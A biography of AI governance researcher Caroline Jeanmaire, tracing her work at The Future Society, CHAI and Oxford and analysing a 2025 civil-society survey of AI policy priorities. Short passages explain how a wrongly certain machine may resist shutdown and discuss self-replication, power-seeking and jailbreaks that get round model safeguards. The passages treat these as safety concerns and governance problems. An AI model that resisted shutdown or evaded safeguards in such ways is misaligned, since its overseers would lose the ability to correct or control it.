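# Caroline Jeanmaire: a professional biography

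## Education, climate negotiations and first work at The Future Society, to 2019

Caroline Jeanmaire researches AI governance and came to the subject from international climate negotiations. She started in the field at The Future Society, a nonprofit AI policy organisation, and later worked at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. She began a doctorate at Oxford in 2021 and was back at The Future Society by April 2025.

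AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people develop and use AI. Practitioners often divide its tools into "hard law", which is binding regulation, and "soft law", such as industry guidelines, codes of conduct and technical standards. In *Maturing efficient processes for global governance of AI*, a 2018 workshop proposal for the Internet Governance Forum, The Future Society argued for combining the two because they work on different timescales and involve different communities. It also argued for governing AI internationally, because firms and states competing to develop the technology fastest may let ethical and safety standards slip.

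AI safety is a neighbouring field of research and practice aimed at keeping AI systems reliable, under control and from causing serious harm. It overlaps with governance. For example, safety researchers might devise a test of whether a system will accept a shutdown command, and governance covers who must run the test and what happens if the system fails.

### Education

Two short biographies are the main record of Jeanmaire's early career. One comes from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies and made her a fellow in 2020, and the other from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Neither includes the dates of her degrees.

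Both institutions credit her with a bachelor's degree in political sciences from Sciences Po in Paris, but they describe her master's degrees differently. The Foresight Institute's *Caroline Jeanmaire* lists two, one in International Relations from Peking University and one in International Public Management from Sciences Po. The Blavatnik School of Government lists a "dual master's degree in International Relations" from the two universities. These may well be the same degrees, since students on a dual degree usually study at two universities and receive a diploma from each, and the diplomas can have different titles.

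She also studied at Tufts University in Massachusetts and at its graduate school of international affairs, the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy. The Foresight Institute mentions no degree from either. She speaks English, French, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese.

### Climate negotiations

According to the Foresight Institute, Jeanmaire took part in climate negotiations from 2015, at the large conferences and at "technical intersessions", the working meetings that governments hold between them. The main conference is the yearly Conference of the Parties (COP) to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The Blavatnik School of Government reports that she was a youth delegate to the United Nations with the French delegation for two years.

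UN records support most of this. The UNFCCC (2017) listed her, without a title, among the French participants at COP23, held in Bonn in November 2017. The UNFCCC's *Provisional list of registered participants* (2018) for COP24, held in Katowice, Poland, from 2 to 14 December 2018, lists her as a "Jeune Déléguée" (young delegate) under the French ministry for the ecological transition, along with Cécile Choley and Côme Girschig. The secretariat compiled that list before the conference opened, so on its own it shows that she registered, not that she attended. The two conferences fit the two years in the Oxford biography, though the match is an inference.

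A youth delegate is a young person whom a government includes in its official delegation. Most young people at a COP attend as observers with a non-governmental organisation, and governments can close negotiating sessions to observers. Countries fill the role differently. France registered its three young delegates for Katowice under a ministry, whereas Finland's youth climate representative came from Allianssi, a national youth organisation. Young people outside the delegations had their own events, including an "Intergenerational Inquiry" open to youth groups, governments and the press, according to the UNFCCC's *Youth Lend Ideas, Truth, Passionate Voice to COP24*. There is no public account of which strands of the talks Jeanmaire followed or what she contributed to the French position.

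### The Future Society

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded The Future Society in 2014 at Harvard's public policy school, the Harvard Kennedy School, which incubated it. In *Interview with Nicolas Miailhe* (Mac Donald, 2023), he said he had spent fifteen years in the technology industry, working on industrial cooperation and technology transfer. He said he had grown worried that AI was advancing without rules or institutions to govern it, especially between countries. The organisation calls itself a "think-and-do tank". It does research, runs meetings and training, and advises governments.

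In its early years, The Future Society had close ties to business and to one government, though Miailhe describes it as independent of industry. Nicolas Economou, one of its directors, was also chief executive of H5, a company that sells AI systems for legal work. Cyrus Hodes, who ran its AI programme in early 2018, later advised both The Future Society and the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI.

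Jeanmaire joined The Future Society as an AI policy researcher and project manager. Neither biography gives a start date, but both credit her with helping to organise a forum in February 2018, so she had probably started by the beginning of that year. Her climate work must have overlapped with this job for at least part of 2018, since COP24 took place ten months after the forum. The Foresight Institute places the climate work before the job, which cannot be quite right.

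### The global civic debate

The Foresight Institute lists the results of "a global civic debate on AI governance" among the subjects on which Jeanmaire published. The Future Society ran the debate as a seven-month public consultation, with 21 events and a curated online forum in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Its 17 partners included the French data protection authority and the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent.

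About 2,200 people took part, according to The Future Society's September 2018 executive summary, *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 702 wrote something. Participants submitted 1,291 written proposals and cast 2,074 votes, which together probably account for the "more than 3,300 contributions" in the summary. In its workshop proposal for the Internet Governance Forum, The Future Society described these as more than 3,300 policy proposals, over twice the number in its own tally. Because the participants were people interested enough to join, and fewer than a third of them wrote anything, their views cannot be taken as public opinion in the countries they came from.

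The organisers drew seven insights from the discussion. Participants had different expectations of AI but shared a wish to be able to trust it. They wanted governance that could change with the technology, and they feared what might happen if people were no longer in the chain of command. The organisers judged that concerns about losing control and about major failures in AI-dependent systems deserved careful attention. They also hoped that blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, could help secure data, but acknowledged that most such uses were untried.

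Four groups of recommendations followed:

- **Better evidence for policymakers.** The main proposal was an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, a large group of scientists and other experts who would regularly assess the state of the field. A second was a centre for applying AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The same group of proposals called for a move from "United States versus China" to "United States with China", with the aim of narrowing the gap between the two countries' technical standards and business models.
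- **Global governance.** Participants favoured international technical standards and codes of conduct that different cultures could adapt. They also wanted governments to explore whether data flows, autonomous drones and lethal autonomous weapons needed treaties.
- **Data.** The proposals included a regulated global exchange for data and methods by which AI systems could detect and correct their own bias.
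- **Unemployment.** Here the ideas were lifelong training, and financial modelling of what it would cost different countries to rebuild their social safety nets.

Fear of losing control over AI is prominent among the insights, but the recommendations barely reflect it, except those on drones and weapons. Most concern institutions, data and jobs.

The Future Society published the summary without naming individual authors. Jeanmaire's biography is therefore the only evidence that she wrote about the results, and it does not make clear whether she worked on this summary, a longer report or a separate article.

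### The Dubai forums

The Global Governance of AI Forum, as Jeanmaire's biographies call it, was usually called the Global Governance of AI Roundtable. It was part of the World Government Summit, an annual gathering of political leaders, international organisations and experts in Dubai. The first roundtable took place on 10 February 2018 under the auspices of Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, the Emirates' Minister of State for AI. Almost 100 people from more than 20 countries attended, according to *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018), a Future Society press release on Business Wire.

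The Future Society's role in organising the event is less clear, because its own accounts differ. In the press release, it wrote that the hosts had invited it to contribute to the planning and the discussions. In its proposal to the Internet Governance Forum later that year, it wrote that it had led the planning, on a commission from the minister. Either way, the government convened the event, and one of the stated aims was to produce policy options that the Emirates could use as a pioneer in the field.

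The 2018 participants discussed which values countries should jointly uphold and how much human intervention different AI systems need. They also considered practical tools such as regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company test a new technology under supervision. For the second roundtable, on 10 February 2019, the organisers wanted proposals that governments could put into practice. Attendance rose to 250, according to the World Government Summit's *Governance of A.I. Roundtable*.

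Preparation for the 2019 meeting in Dubai began in October 2018. The organisers' plan is in an annex to a report by Juárez Mojica (2019), a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator who attended. It listed fourteen topics, with four for each participant. The organising team drafted a background paper on each topic and planned two rounds of calls with the experts, the first to improve the paper and choose the most pressing questions, and the second to prepare for the meeting. Each topic then became a committee in Dubai. The schedule ran until January, overlapping with the Katowice climate conference.

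Jeanmaire managed two of these committees. The first, on the geopolitics of AI, belonged to a group of topics on the rise of the technology and the policies around it. The second, which the Foresight Institute calls "International Panel on AI research", was most likely the one listed in the organisers' plan as "IP AI: International Cooperation on the Global Governance of AI".

The idea for the panel had come out of the civic debate and was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The Future Society hoped that a comparable body for AI would give policymakers an agreed set of facts. Jeanmaire knew from the climate talks how governments negotiate over a global risk, which would have been useful on this committee, but there is no record that she helped devise the proposal.

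"Managed" probably means she organised the work rather than chaired it. The roundtable brought in outside experts as chairs, including Marek Havrda of the AI company GoodAI, who led a subcommittee on gradual economic and social change. If her committees followed the general plan, her job would have included the background papers and the calls.

No published conclusions from her two committees are known, but two participants wrote about the roundtable as a whole. In *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019*, Havrda (2019) concluded that experts understood the immediate and existential risks of AI fairly well but had neglected those in between. He also favoured a "CERN for AI", a joint international effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), along with agreements on how to share the benefits. CERN is the particle physics laboratory that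 European states fund together.

Juárez Mojica took part in four sessions, on standards, government capability, education and the infrastructure for civilian drones. In the drone session, he suggested that operators pay licence fees, as telephone companies do for radio spectrum. He reported an exchange of examples and suggestions, which fell short of the governance framework the organisers had hoped to assemble.

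### Writing on geopolitics and on the United States and China

The other two subjects in Jeanmaire's list of publications are the geopolitics of AI and "US-China industry levers of cooperation on AI". The Foresight Institute gives no titles, dates or co-authors for her work on either. The Future Society's best-known texts on these subjects from the period are by other people.

The organisation worked through business leaders to build understanding between the United States and China. According to Coresight Research, it hosted the first US-China AI Tech Summit with the AI Alliance of Silicon Valley and China's AI Industry Alliance. The meeting took place in June, probably in 2018, at Half Moon Bay, California. *The Future Is Cognitive*, a short article by Economou, Miailhe and Hodes, argued that no international framework for AI could succeed without the two countries that invest most in the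 technology, and that their markets, supply chains and research were already deeply entangled. It presented the summit as a proof of concept for such dialogue and acknowledged that the dialogue would be sensitive. It did not address the obvious difficulty of whether goodwill among companies could survive rivalry between their governments. Jeanmaire's work on industry "levers" clearly belongs to this line of thought, but she is not credited on the article.

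Miailhe alone wrote the article on geopolitics, *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence: The Return of Empires?* (2018), which appeared in the autumn issue of the French journal *Politique étrangère*. He wrote that Africa had become a battleground for "digital empires" and that Europe had fallen behind and was responding with regulation. Jeanmaire managed the Dubai committee on the same subject a few months later. Her own text on geopolitics may have been that committee's background paper, since the organising team wrote one for each topic, but no signed copy is available to confirm this.

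## Work at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and doctoral study at Oxford

In 2019 Jeanmaire moved to the University of California, Berkeley, as Director of Strategic Research and Partnerships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). According to CHAI's *Our People*, she held the post until 2021. CHAI gives no months, but she probably started after the second Dubai roundtable that February. She was still in the job in December 2020 and began her doctorate at Oxford in 2021.

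### CHAI's aims

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, leads CHAI, which opened in 2016. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with global catastrophic risks, recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, hoping that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a research field. By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, with branches at Michigan and Cornell.

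The centre's work starts from a criticism of how people usually build AI. Under the "standard model", as Russell (2020) called it in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, designers give a system a fixed objective to pursue. This goes wrong when the objective leaves out something people care about. His example was social media, where algorithms choose posts to maximise users' "engagement". He argued that this had driven people towards extremes and eroded civility.

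CHAI's alternative is based on three principles: the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, it is uncertain what that future is, and it treats human behaviour as evidence of what people prefer. CHAI's researchers express this mathematically as an "assistance game", in which a person and a machine both work towards the person's goals but only the person knows them.

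Uncertainty of this kind gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot calculates that a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 points or -8 points to its owner. Going ahead is worth 1 point on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the owner knows which it is, the robot does best by letting her decide, which is worth 5 points on average because she will approve the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad.

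Russell acknowledged a gap in this result. If the machine starts from bad assumptions and becomes wrongly certain of what people want, it no longer gains anything by deferring to them and may resist shutdown.

CHAI calls its goal "provably beneficial" AI. Russell (2023) explained in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that designers must be able to prove that a system will work in situations they did not expect, not just that it seems to work. He cited programs that play the board game Go better than any human, which CHAI researchers beat with a strategy so silly that no human player would fall for it.

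Russell also thought that a safety method was useless if nobody adopted it. CHAI therefore worked to persuade other AI researchers, advise governments and reach the public, and this work made up much of Jeanmaire's job.

### Director of Strategic Research and Partnerships

Jeanmaire led CHAI's strategy for partnerships and external relations. CHAI describes this as building a research community around AI safety and managing relationships with "key stakeholders". She also researched how countries might coordinate to keep AI systems safe and reliable. CHAI had only five non-research staff in 2020, so she probably did much of the organising herself.

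Only a few records show specifically what she did. At EAGx 2020, a conference in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, she was an "ambassador" to six fellows. In this role, CHAI staff and students advised people interested in AI safety. On 21 October 2020 she opened the online launch of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, a book on the ethics and safety movement in AI, according to CHAI's *Watch the Book Launch of The Alignment Problem* (2020).

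CHAI's main tool for building a research community was its annual workshop. CHAI (2020) reported that attendance grew from 30 in 2017 to about 150 in 2020, when the workshop moved online because of the pandemic. Organisers chose participants from recommendations by previous attendees. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported making significant changes to their work as a result. That is encouraging, though the participants already cared about the subject and were judging the effect on themselves. The workshop falls clearly within Jeanmaire's duties, but CHAI's accounts of it do not mention her.

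The progress report also does not credit Jeanmaire with any part in the centre's work with China, though she probably had some part in it, given her Mandarin and her earlier writing on US-China cooperation. CHAI wanted to help policymakers avoid an arms race in which countries deployed unsafe systems to keep ahead of one another. It invited 24 Chinese participants to the 2020 workshop and hosted an online meeting for the Tianxia Fellowship that April. Russell spoke at China's World Peace Forum and held a long meeting with Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The report also does not name Jeanmaire in connection with the comments CHAI sent to the European Union in 2019 and the US government in 2020 on their plans for overseeing AI.

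The Foresight Institute awarded her a fellowship in AI governance in 2020. Its profile of her lists her research at CHAI as her subject and mentions no separate project for the fellowship. That December she was also named one of the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" for 2021, an annual list compiled by the organisation Women in AI Ethics partly to draw attention to newer people in the field, according to CHAI's *Caroline Jeanmaire Recognized in 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics List* (2020).

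### Positive AI Economic Futures

Jeanmaire's best-documented work at CHAI was on Positive AI Economic Futures, a project about what a good economy would look like if AI could do most of what people now do for a living. Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée, a senior adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger, launched it in April 2020. Both men sat on the World Economic Forum's Global AI Council.

Jeanmaire and Russell organised the first workshop, held online, according to CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020). Under its programme on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended up to $50,000 for the Forum to support a workshop in the series. Open Philanthropy hoped the workshop would produce policy recommendations that could lead to future prosperity.

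The organisers planned to run the series until December 2020. They brought together economists, AI researchers and science-fiction writers, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons and the novelists Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu. Interviews with 14 leading economists followed. More than 150 people took part in the workshops and interviews.

Russell and Bouée (2020), in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, explained why they wanted novelists at the workshops. Many people had written about the painful changes that automation might bring, but far fewer had described an outcome worth aiming for. Even optimistic economists, they wrote, expected a world in which everyone lived well but few people had a useful role, like passengers on a cruise ship. They also credited science fiction with "astounding accuracy" in predicting technology. This is generous, since people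 remember the predictions that came true and forget the rest. But the organisers wanted possible goals, which a novelist can supply without being a good forecaster. Alongside the workshops, the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions, organised a contest for short films about the future economy.

The final report came out on 22 November 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021). Russell led it with Daniel Susskind, an economist at Oxford and King's College London. By then Jeanmaire was also connected with Oxford, and the Blavatnik School of Government credited her with contributing to the workshops when it announced the report.

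*Positive AI Economic Futures*, Catenacci's (2022) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists seven contributors in alphabetical order: Hendrik Abel, Sebastian Haag, Jeanmaire, Russell, Conor Sanchez, Susskind and Risto Uuk. The order therefore doesn't show who did what. Jeanmaire clearly helped set up and run the workshops, but it is unknown whether she drafted any of the report. Its proposals came from a large group whose members disagreed with one another.

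#### The forecast behind the project

*6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021), an article introducing the report, relied on a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. The median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at essentially every task within 45 years. Respondents disagreed widely, and some thought it might never happen. Russell and Susskind argued that the mere possibility deserved attention, because such machines could worsen inequality and deprive many people of a source of purpose and social contact.

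The researchers surveyed for the 2018 paper answered in 2016, which put the halfway point at about 2061. Grace and colleagues got almost the same date, 2060, when they repeated the survey in 2022. Their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers put it at 2047.

#### The dispute over basic income

The participants disagreed about what people should do once machines could do most jobs. One camp welcomed the end of traditional work and thought people would use their freedom to explore, volunteer and improve themselves. Most of its members supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The camp conceded that schools hardly prepare anyone for a life without economic pressure.

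The other camp thought that traditional work might remain essential. They called basic income an admission of failure because they thought it assumed that most people would have nothing of economic value to offer and that machines would have to feed, house and entertain them. They expected people to make a living from services that depend on human contact, such as therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building. They admitted that people would need to become much better at this work, and that neither education nor science currently offers much help.

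The disagreement depends on whether anyone would still pay for human labour. If machines outperformed people at every task, they would also be better tutors and therapists, and human ones could keep their jobs only if clients preferred a person simply for being human. Some clients surely would, but the second camp's case requires enough of them to employ most of the population, which is much less certain. The first camp has a different problem, since a basic income replaces wages but doesn't settle whether people would find the free time worthwhile.

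Both camps wanted large changes to education and research. Russell and Susskind added that either future would need a fair way to share the gains from automation.

#### The six scenarios

The participants developed six visions of a good future. Catenacci described the policies and main difficulty of each in her summary.

| Scenario | What happens | Main difficulty | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | AI makes the world economy ten times larger, and people everywhere share the gains | Human labour may lose so much value that a few billionaires own nearly everything | A global tax regime, redistribution and better unemployment insurance |
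| Realigned companies | Large companies develop AI that benefits humanity, without holding too much power | Digital markets tend to concentrate wealth and power in a few "superstar" firms | New forms of corporate ownership and updated antitrust rules |
| Flexible labour markets | People adapt and find work in new professions | Those most likely to lose their jobs are often the least able to take up new ones | Education, retraining in later life and stronger safety nets |
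| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation and favours tools that raise demand for workers | Existing tax systems reward companies for automating | Incentives for technology that complements workers, and taxes on automation where necessary |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do the dangerous and boring tasks, and people do more rewarding work | Employers may use AI to watch workers closely and set harsh targets | Stronger unions, more workers on company boards and protection of working conditions |
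| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | People need to work less and find meaning in unpaid activities | Many people may find life without work empty, and some may lose interest in education | Basic income and support for community activities |

Some of these futures are incompatible. Under human-centric AI, governments would discourage automation, whereas civic empowerment depends on machines taking over most work. Flexible labour markets and fulfilling jobs both depend on most people still having paid work, which is hard to reconcile with the project's premise that AI will eventually do the great majority of it. They make more sense as plans for the decades before then.

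Shared prosperity and civic empowerment fit the premise better, but both need someone to collect and distribute the gains from automation, which is probably the hardest part of the scheme. Companies can move profits between countries, so the global tax regime would need the cooperation of governments that compete for investment. According to Catenacci, one option was to attach conditions to basic income, such as a requirement to study, although a payment with conditions is no longer a basic income in the usual sense.

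Russell and Susskind wrote that none of the six scenarios was clearly achievable or clearly desirable, and they offered the report as the start of a wider discussion.

### Doctoral study at Oxford

The Blavatnik School of Government lists Jeanmaire as "DPhil 2021". A DPhil is Oxford's name for a research doctorate. 2021 is almost certainly the year she began, because CHAI's alumni page describes her as still working on the degree. CHAI gives her field as public policy.

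She studies international coordination to make AI systems safe and reliable. This continues the research she did at Berkeley, which the Foresight Institute described in almost the same words in 2020.

Governments could coordinate in several ways, some much more demanding than others. A scientific panel, like the one her Dubai committee discussed, requires only that governments accept a common account of the facts. Shared technical standards require companies to change how they build their systems. A treaty that limits what countries may develop is more demanding still, because each government would want to check that the others were complying. Jeanmaire had seen comparable negotiations first-hand. CHAI lists her at four successive UN climate conferences, from COP21, the 2015 meeting that produced the Paris Agreement, to COP24. There is no record of whether her doctoral research uses climate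 agreements as a model.

Neither Oxford's profile of her nor CHAI's gives a thesis title, a supervisor, a completion date or any publications from the doctorate.

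## Return to The Future Society and the 2025 survey of AI governance priorities

By April 2025 Jeanmaire had returned to The Future Society, this time as a Senior Associate. Her title comes from the byline of *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), a report on which AI policies civil society organisations considered most urgent. It is the only publication known from her second period there. There is no public record of when she returned or whether she has since left. She could have returned at any point after leaving CHAI in 2021, perhaps while still working on her doctorate.

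Two of her three co-authors were colleagues. Niki Iliadis was The Future Society's Director of Global AI Governance, and Tereza Zoumpalova was an associate who had worked on the organisation's part in the Paris AI Action Summit, according to The Future Society's *Tereza Zoumpalova*. The third, Jessica Galissaire, managed studies and partnerships at Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy. Jeanmaire is listed first, out of alphabetical order, which often means that the first author did most of the writing, but the report has no breakdown of who did what.

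### From the Paris summit to ten proposals

The AI Action Summit brought governments, companies and researchers to Paris in February 2025. Jeanmaire and her co-authors credited it with some useful initiatives, including a foundation called Current AI and a leaderboard comparing how much energy AI models use. They thought major risks would probably remain unchecked without enforceable rules, and they wanted to know which ones civil society would prioritize.

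They built on a consultation before the summit that gathered views from more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations. The Future Society led the expert part, drawing on academics, nonprofits, unions and scientific bodies across five continents, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

On the morning of 11 February, The Future Society, Renaissance Numérique and five other organisations held an official side event at a law firm's offices in Paris. After hearing the results of the consultation, the 61 participants used an online polling platform to submit proposals for filling gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed these into 15 priorities, which The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique then reduced to ten to make voting easier.

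From 15 to 25 February they circulated the list through civil society networks and professional contacts and asked organisations to rank the items on it. The 44 respondents were anonymous and described themselves as representing civil society organisations, think tanks or academic institutions. Renaissance Numérique's version of the report has "40" in the title, while The Future Society's has "44".

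Condensing the list probably affected the result, because some of the ten proposals contain several ideas. The one on red lines, or outright prohibitions, covers "high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems incompatible with human rights obligations". A group campaigning against facial recognition and a group worried about humans losing control of AI could both put it first without agreeing on what to ban. The proposal on third-party audits, in which an independent body examines an AI system or its developer, also includes checks on companies' safety promises and penalties for breaking them, while the proposal for regular summits contains only that one idea.

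### The ranking

The authors sorted the proposals into four groups after the vote.

| Rank | Proposal | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding red lines for certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems | Enforcement | 7.25 |
| 2 | Mandatory third-party audits of general-purpose AI, with checks on safety commitments and penalties | Enforcement | 6.52 |
| 3 | Crisis management frameworks and rapid-response security protocols | Risk management | 5.98 |
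| 4 | Strong protection for whistleblowers | Risk management | 5.27 |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including organisations from the Global South | Inclusive governance | 4.73 |
| 6 | Support for the international network of AI safety and security institutes | Risk management | 4.36 |
| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks, effects and governance gaps | Risk management | 4.21 |
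| 8 | Large "AI for Good" collaborations in areas such as health, climate and education | Beneficial applications | 3.77 |
| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections in AI governance | Beneficial applications | 3.57 |
| 10 | Regular high-level summits modelled on environmental conferences | Inclusive governance | 3.16 |

The main proposal from The Future Society's 2018 civic debate was a scientific panel on AI, but scientific reports ranked seventh in the 2025 survey. Summits modelled on the kind of conference Jeanmaire had attended as a youth delegate ranked last. The two exercises involved different people and asked different questions, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Respondents may have felt less need to ask for more summits because governments had already held several on AI by 2025.

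Respondents also ranked civil society's own role only fifth. Just before the summit, Renaissance Numérique (2025) had called for a "full and permanent seat at the table" for civil society, in an appeal that Galissaire signed. If respondents had simply voted for their own interests, or for the organisers' campaign, this proposal should have ranked higher.

### What the scores measure

An organisation's first choice earned 10 points, its second choice 9, and so on down to 1 point for tenth place. Each proposal's score is its average across the 44 organisations.

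A complete ranking uses 55 points (10 + 9 + 8 and so on down to 1), so the ten averages should add up to 55 if everyone ranked everything. They add up to 48.82, a gap too large for rounding to explain. The likely reason is that some organisations left proposals unranked and that these counted as zero. This fits the survey's explanation of the scale, in which a score of 0 would mean that nobody had ranked the item.

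The missing points mean that organisations left quite a lot of proposals unranked. If every organisation had ranked seven and skipped three, the averages would add up to 49. The total would be almost the same if 26 organisations had ranked all ten and the other 18 had ranked only their top five.

This makes the low scores hard to interpret. If every organisation had ranked every option, the 3.16 for summits would mean an average position between seventh and eighth. But summits would also score about 3.1 if 23 organisations had ranked them fifth and the other 21 had left them out. Some of those 21 might have opposed the idea, and others might have stopped filling in the form.

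There is a separate problem with the word "consensus". The authors treated higher scores as signs of stronger consensus, and they wrote that respondents had shown "overwhelming consensus on legally binding measures". An average measures how high a proposal came overall, which is different from how far people agreed about it. Here are two ways in which red lines could have scored exactly 7.25:

- **A split vote.** Half the organisations (22) put red lines first, 11 put them sixth and 11 put them seventh.
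- **Near-unanimity.** Eleven organisations put red lines third and the other 33 put them fourth.

In the first case, half the respondents thought five or six other things were more urgent than red lines. In the second, nearly everyone agreed, but nobody thought they were the top priority. Unlike the average, the share of organisations that put red lines in their top three would tell these cases apart.

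Small differences between scores mean little in a survey of this size. The safety institutes scored 0.15 higher than the scientific reports, which is about seven points across all 44 organisations. A single organisation that had ranked the institutes first and the reports last could have reversed the order by swapping them. The order of red lines and summits is much more secure, because about 180 points separate them.

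Elsewhere, the survey report is more careful. It calls the sample "modest", says that it could not represent all of civil society, and presents the ranking as a starting point for discussion. It also notes that a low rank did not make a proposal unimportant, since all ten had come through the earlier consultation. Within those limits, the survey is reasonable evidence that the organisations it reached gave enforcement a higher priority than more summits, but the figures do not support the phrase "overwhelming consensus".

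### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The paper made recommendations to six international bodies and frameworks. For example, it recommended that the OECD expand its monitor of AI incidents and that NATO adopt standards for verifying AI systems. The most immediate opportunity was in the European Union, where experts were finishing a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

The Code belongs to the EU's AI Act of 2024. Much of the Act regulates AI according to its intended use, which works for a system that screens job applications but not for a model that can both write software and give medical advice. The EU therefore decided to regulate general-purpose AI at the level of the underlying model, as the Centre for Future Generations' *EU AI Act* explains. Every provider must meet transparency requirements. Providers of the riskier models, which take more computing power to train, must also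 prevent harm to public health, safety, security, rights and society.

The Act sets out these duties in fairly general terms, and the Code describes in detail how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

Jeanmaire and colleagues recommended four measures for the Code: independent audits covering bias, transparency and accountability; clear verification with penalties; strong whistleblower protection; and crisis response protocols. They did not include red lines, which had ranked first in the survey. This makes sense because a voluntary code cannot create a legally binding ban. It cannot create penalties either, so the recommendation on penalties was in effect one for the Act.

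The EU published the final Code in July 2025. It partly matches the recommendations:

- **Audits.** Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can do without if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The tests concern large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and there is no general audit for bias.
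- **Penalties.** The Code has none of its own. The Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its timetable gave the Commission this power from 2 August 2026.
- **Whistleblowers.** Signatories agree to tell staff every year about their whistleblower policy, and not to retaliate against anyone who takes well-founded concerns about large-scale risks to the authorities. Under the Act's timetable, the EU's general whistleblower law has also covered reports of breaches of the Act since August 2026.
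- **Crises.** Signatories must report serious incidents within fixed periods, from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. This helps the authorities find out about an emergency, but it is much less than the plan for containing one that the survey proposal described.

The report and the Code differ most on audits. In the report, David Harris of UC Berkeley argued that AI companies should not "grade their own homework" and called for certified outside auditors. Under the Code, companies still choose their evaluators and write their own safety frameworks, which the EU's AI Office then reviews. Outside testing of a model is useful, but it does not show whether the company has kept its other promises.

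None of this shows that the survey influenced the Code. The drafting was already well advanced by April 2025, and many of the hundreds of organisations and experts who took part wanted similar things. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *What makes a good AI law*, described the survey as a gauge of an emerging consensus but saw a "significant gap" between its principles and the detailed drafting a law needs.

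Jeanmaire is also not known to have advocated on the AI Act under her own name. Others at The Future Society specialise in it. Kathrin Gardhouse, also a senior associate, advises on implementing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Kathrin Gardhouse*. Yohann Ralle is Director of European AI Governance, according to his OECD profile, *Yohann Ralle*.

### Red lines after the survey

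Red lines became a major campaign for The Future Society later in 2025. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes restrictions on what people do with AI from restrictions on what an AI system itself does. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance in public places restricts the operator, even if the system is capable of it. A ban on helping with biological weapons can apply to the system, which would then have to refuse however cleverly a user asked.

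The AI Act already prohibits certain uses, including public social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. Limits on a system's own behaviour are harder to write and enforce. Stuart Russell, Jeanmaire's former director at CHAI, argued in the survey report that developers should have to demonstrate "with high confidence" that their systems would never exceed such limits.

First, someone has to define the line precisely enough to test. The OECD post compares two candidates. "Self-replication", in which a system copies itself without human approval, involves actions that an evaluator can identify. "Power-seeking" is much vaguer, since a system might request more computing power just to finish a harmless task. The post suggests narrowing the definition to actions that substantially increase the system's ability to achieve goals in future. Even that could cover downloading a useful program, so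 regulators would probably need a list of exceptions.

Then the developer has to prove that the system will not cross the line. The post concedes that developers of today's large language models "probably" cannot do this, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough to rule out a behaviour, and people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The post concludes that developers who cannot provide this proof should build AI differently.

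A strict rule of this kind would keep current language models off the market until someone found a way to verify them. The post defends the rule by comparing it to nuclear power, where an operator must show that the risk of an accident is extremely low before starting a reactor. The comparison is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the known behaviour of pumps, valves and fuel, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Governments would have to choose between withdrawing products that people already rely on and accepting weaker evidence, such as good test results.

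Third-party audits, the survey's second priority, would not remove this difficulty. An auditor can catch a model helping with a biological weapon, but a model that passes every test may still fail on a prompt nobody tried. Audits are better suited to red lines on use, because an inspector can check what an organisation has done with its system.

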